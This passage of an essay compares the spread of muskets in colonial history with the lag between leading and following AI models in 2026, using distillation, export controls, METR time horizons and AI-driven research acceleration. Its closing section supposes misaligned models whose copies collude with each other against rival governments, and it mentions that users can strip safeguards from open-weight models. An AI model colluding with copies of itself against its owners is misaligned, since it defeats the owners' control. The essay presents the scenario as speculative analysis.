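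Local allies are a bigger problem for the argument. Spaniards made up roughly 1 per cent of Cortés's army at the final assault on Tenochtitlan in May 1521, with about 1,000 men alongside between 80,000 and 200,000 Native warriors. Kokotajlo counts the recruitment of these allies as evidence of Spanish cunning. But the Tlaxcalans, the most important of them, had their own reasons to fight the Aztecs and might have described the war as theirs. Afonso's record is also less complete than Kokotajlo suggests. He was seizing ports rather than empires, and he failed to take Aden in 1513 and secured Hormuz only in 1515.

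For AI, the speed of these conquests matters more than the size of the armies. Tenochtitlan fell in August 1521, two years and four months after Cortés landed. Even the skilled smiths of Tanegashima needed one or two years to copy a musket, and Japan took about thirty years to build armies partly around it. The Aztecs had no ironworking and no horses, so they could not have done the same before the city fell, however quickly they learned.

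The Incas had slightly longer. Manco Inca, whom the Spaniards had installed as a puppet ruler, rebelled in 1536, four years after Pizarro's arrival. His men wiped out four columns of Spanish reinforcements and captured their horses and weapons. Spanish accounts describe Inca warriors with captured swords and helmets, Manco riding a horse, and a few captured guns, for which Spanish prisoners had to prepare the powder. Manco could not make more guns, and he failed to retake Cuzco. His successors held out in the mountains until 1572.

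### The gap between AI models in 2026

Most measures compare American models with Chinese ones, or closed models with open-weight ones. A closed model runs on computers its developer controls, and customers send it requests. Developers of open-weight models publish the trained parameters, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, so anyone with suitable hardware can run it. Most of the best open-weight models are Chinese, so the two comparisons overlap.

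Epoch AI, a research institute, combines the results of many tests into a single index. By this measure, every leading model since 2023 has been American, and Chinese models have been seven months behind on average. The gap has ranged from four to fourteen months.

Epoch AI found that open-weight models lagged the world's best model by an average of four months between January and May 2026. For each day in that period, it took the best open-weight model available and found the most recent date on which the world's best model was not significantly better. The average lag rises to six months if the open-weight model must have the higher score. For example, Kimi K2.6, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in April 2026, scored 151.6. That was higher than OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, which scored 150, but lower than Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released in November 2025, which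 scored 153.5.

Two government bodies also test the models. In May 2026, CAISI, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, put the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 about eight months behind the leading American models. Britain's AI Security Institute, which tested only hacking ability, reports in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that open-weight models lag by four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page lists a lag of six to seven months for hacking in October 2026.

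| Period | Comparison | Lag in months | Evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 2023 | Chinese and American models, general ability | 7 on average, range 4 to 14 | Epoch AI |
| January to May 2026 | Open-weight and closed models, general ability | 4, or 6 by the stricter test | Epoch AI |
| May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 and American models, general ability | About 8 | CAISI |
| July 2026 | Open-weight and closed models, hacking | 4 to 7 | AISI |
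| October 2026 | Open-weight and closed models, hacking | 6 to 7 | Epoch AI |

Some reports describe a much smaller gap. The Next Web's *Stanford's AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) gives the difference between the best American and Chinese models as 2.7 per cent, down from at least 17.5 percentage points in May 2023. This is a difference in scores, and it could still take months to close. Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026) reports that Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July 2026, nearly eliminated the American lead. It had beaten models from Anthropic and OpenAI at front-end coding, or building the parts of a website that users see.

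Kimi K3 did much worse at hacking. In the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), it completed an average of 17 steps of a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, while the best American models completed 28.5. In another test, on 41 flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome, the best American models gained full control in an average of 20 cases, and Kimi K3 in none. A follower can evidently catch up in one skill while remaining far behind in another.

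Public tests also make followers look closer to the leaders than they are, because developers can tune their models to do well on them. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 sets of tests and finds that open models are four to six months behind on public tests but eight to ten months behind on private ones. This gives some reason to trust the longer estimates in the table more than the shorter ones.

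None of these measures covers the best models that companies have built but not released. If American companies held their models back three months longer than Chinese companies, a public gap of seven months would mean a real gap of ten. Outsiders cannot check the real gap, and it matters most when a company is using an unreleased model for its own research.

### What a lag of seven months is worth

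As with earlier weapons, the value of a lead in AI depends on how fast the leader is improving. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, measures their "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need to do the tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months.

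If the horizon doubles every D months, a leader who starts at h₀ reaches h₀ × 2^(t/D) after t months. A follower L months behind on the same path has only reached h₀ × 2^((t−L)/D). Dividing the first by the second gives the leader's advantage:

leader's horizon ÷ follower's horizon = 2^(L/D)

If the follower is 7 months behind and the length of tasks that models can do doubles every 3.6 months, the leader's model can do tasks about 3.8 times as long as the follower's can. If the leader's model could do 27-hour tasks, the follower's could do tasks of about 7 hours. The table adds a slower doubling time for comparison.

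| Lag | Factor if the horizon doubles every 3.6 months | Factor if it doubles every 7.2 months |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 2.2 | 1.5 |
| 7 months | 3.8 | 2.0 |
| 9 months | 5.7 | 2.4 |
| 14 months | 14.8 | 3.8 |

The figure of 3.8 combines two different measures. The seven-month lag comes from Epoch AI's index of many tests, while the doubling time comes from METR's tasks, most of which involve software. Chinese models may be more or less than seven months behind on METR's tasks. METR's measure also grows by doubling, whereas Epoch AI finds that its index has risen in a straight line, by 14 points a year, since the first "reasoning" models of September 2024. The index has no natural zero, so its scores can't show that one model is 3.8 times as good as another.

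Errors in METR's doubling time would make less difference. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reworked the analysis to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to do the tasks, and the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent. That would put the factor for a seven-month lag between about 3.4 and 4.5. The horizons themselves could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but if the error is the same for the leader and the follower, it cancels out when one horizon is divided by the other.

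It is harder to say what 3.8 times the task length means in practice. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are all about equally hard for AI. A model can therefore go from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks much more easily than from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, though both are tenfold increases. Above half an hour, difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of task length, so the step from 7 hours to 27 is probably a real increase in difficulty.

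Muskets improved far more slowly. Between 1600 and 1750, French infantry's rate of successful fire doubled about every 45 years. At that pace, a seven-month lead would have raised the rate of fire by less than 1 per cent, and a 3.8-fold lead would have taken almost 90 years to build. A ruler who bought twenty-year-old muskets had nearly the best available, whereas an AI model that old would be useless against a current one.

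A model that is months behind the best American one can still be dangerous. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, a Chinese open-weight model, could turn published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update. Each attack cost about $1,000. An attacker using this method only has to finish before the update arrives.

### How followers keep up

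In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) examines how companies with so much less computing power can stay within months of the leaders.

The most effective method appears to be distillation, in which a company trains a model on the answers of a stronger one. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing this with its model Claude. MiniMax may have collected about 100 billion tokens, the word fragments that models process and generate. Researchers have used about 4 billion tokens to transfer much of the reasoning ability of another model, DeepSeek-R1.

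Distillation works less well as the copy gets smaller or the test gets broader:

| Model | Active parameters | Mathematics problems solved (MATH) | Science questions answered (GPQA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Distilled copy | 32 billion | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Distilled copy | 7 billion | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Distilled copy | 1.5 billion | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The smallest copy kept most of the original model's ability in mathematics but less than half of its ability in science. Anson Ho of Epoch AI guesses that distillation can reduce the computing power a follower needs several times over, but not tenfold. A follower also has to train its model by trial and error, which takes more computing power.

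The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain Kimi K3's poor results at hacking. One possible reason is that the public versions of American models have safeguards against helping with attacks, so a company collecting their answers would get few good examples to copy. The seller of a closed model can also shut a suspicious customer's account or keep its strongest model private. A musket trader had no such power after selling a gun. But rival AI companies may still serve a customer that one company refuses, as competing gun traders did.

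Researchers take knowledge with them when they change jobs, much as gunfounders did, and others work out methods from published hints. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, within seven months of its release. Several companies built reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first. But staff and ideas also move towards the leaders, who pay early-career researchers roughly twice what DeepSeek does. That pull may be weakening, since The Next Web reports that the flow of AI talent to the United States has fallen by 89 per cent since 2017.

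Theft would be the quickest way to catch up. A thief who copied a closed model's parameters would have the whole model at once, without paying to train it. But the parameters do not include the data and methods that produced them, so the thief might be unable to build the next version. The Mohawks were in a similar position, since they could use flintlocks as well as anyone but had to go back to the Dutch for new ones.

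Publishing an open-weight model gives everyone this kind of access legally. AISI warns that developers cannot withdraw a published model and that users can remove its safeguards. A government that later tried to stop the model from spreading would find it even harder than the colonies found it to ban gun sales, because anyone with a copy can make more.

### Computing power and saltpetre

One of the greatest differences between AI and guns is how easily they can be copied. West African states needed decades to arm most of their soldiers because somebody had to make, ship and pay for each musket. Anyone who has an AI model's parameters can copy them onto thousands of machines in a day. A new owner with enough machines can therefore use a model on a large scale almost as soon as they acquire it.

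Those machines are the closest thing in AI to saltpetre. A model cannot run without computing power, just as a musket could not fire without powder. But an AI chip works for years, while a charge of powder was gone after one shot. A buyer cut off from new chips would still have the old ones and would fall behind gradually, whereas Metacom's fighters were short of ammunition within a year.

Advanced chips are also easier to control than saltpetre, which people could dig out of stables in many parts of the world. Only a few companies can make the best AI chips, and the United States restricts their export to China. Epoch AI notes that Chinese companies can get around these controls by smuggling chips or renting computing power abroad, and that China may eventually make enough good chips itself. Ho thinks the gap is unlikely to narrow much in the two or three years after April 2026, and quotes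 Tang Jie of Zhipu AI saying it may be widening.

In late November, Ahmed (2026) suggested in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models could fall as much as nine months behind because of export controls, China's own immature chips and a crackdown on distillation. If the doubling time stayed at 3.6 months, a nine-month lag would raise the leader's advantage from 3.8-fold to 5.7-fold.

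This lead is only two months longer than the average since 2023. Export controls have so far kept China short of computing power, but its companies have not fallen years behind. Spanish restrictions kept the Shoshone short of guns for generations. An AI company can copy some of a rival model's abilities by training its own model on the rival's answers, but the Shoshone had no similar way to copy a gun.

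### Fast copying and slow reorganisation

Political scientists disagree about how long a national lead in AI will probably last. In a 2018 article on AI and the balance of power, Michael Horowitz argued that commercial technologies tend to spread quickly, because companies want to sell them and have many reasons to copy one another. If AI is mainly commercial, the first country to use it in war may not keep its advantage for long. Secret military systems that depend on unusual data or equipment could spread more slowly.

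*Engines of Power* (2023), by Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe, reaches a less reassuring conclusion for countries that are behind in AI. It compares AI with electricity, a general-purpose technology that affected almost every industry. Armies gained from electricity gradually and in many small ways, and the countries that gained most had strong electrical industries and plenty of trained engineers. Buying electrical equipment did not give a country either of these. By this reasoning, a rival could obtain a good AI model quickly and still lag for decades in its ability to use it.

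The history of firearms partly supports both views. Muskets spread much as Horowitz would expect, through traders who wanted to sell them. Drilled infantry spread much more slowly because it needed far more money and reorganisation. The measures of AI lags compare models, which is like comparing muskets. We cannot tell from them whether a Chinese or American ministry would reorganise its work around the same model faster.

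AI could also shorten this slower step, because a model can write software, teach staff and plan a reorganisation. Muskets gave no such help with training soldiers or setting up tax offices. But institutions with something to lose may still hold back a country that has excellent models, just as the janissaries would probably have resisted Selim III's reforms however good the advice he received. A new company or army would have fewer such obstacles.

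### Leads that grow by themselves

AI developers increasingly use their best models to build the next ones, so a lead in AI may help a developer get further ahead. Good cannon did not help gunfounders cast better ones in this way.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how far this has gone at one company. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that METR found AI capabilities advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. He also reports that METR thought AI doing AI research probably caused most of the acceleration. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that Anthropic has already crossed its own threshold for dramatic acceleration, though the company had said only that it might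 do so imminently.

Outsiders cannot check much of this, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. It said the cuts were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". The East India Company guarded its artillery workshops for similar reasons, but Indian rulers could still hire Europeans to teach them, just as AI companies can hire from one another.

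Suppose a follower is seven months behind and the leader alone doubles its pace. A year later, the leader has made two years' worth of progress at the old pace and the follower has made one, so the gap has grown from seven months' worth to nineteen. But if the follower mostly copies the leader through distillation, its pace will rise with the leader's and it may stay about seven months behind, though each of those months will represent more progress than before.

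By late 2026, public measures did not show followers falling further behind. In October they were still six or seven months behind in hacking, well within the range of earlier estimates. But public models may be a poor guide to the gap if the leaders now use their strongest systems mainly inside the company. Followers would have no access to those systems and so could not distil them.

### Copies with goals of their own

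A musket fired for whoever held it, including a thief or an enemy who had picked it up on the battlefield, but an AI model might not do what its holder wants. Researchers call a model misaligned if it pursues goals its developers did not intend. Someone who stole a misaligned model would also get those goals, and might be less likely than its developers to notice them.

Hired soldiers are a better comparison here than weapons. Many of Sindia's European officers deserted him in 1803, and some of the Imbangala mercenaries Portugal used in Angola plundered Portugal's own vassals. Both employers had acquired a foreign or unfamiliar skill without securing the loyalty of the people who had it.

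Catching up might then fail to restore a balance of power. If two rival governments relied on copies of the same misaligned model, the copies might have more in common with each other than with either government. Kokotajlo expects AIs to coordinate well even while they compete, and points out that the Spanish conquerors fought one another throughout their conquests and still ended up in control. The claim about AI is speculative, and copies could also disagree or obey their separate owners. A distilled model, which learns only from another model's answers, may not take on all of that model's goals.

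The new owner of a stolen model could test and retrain it, which Sindia could not do with his officers. But the original developer could do that too, and had better records of how the model was made.
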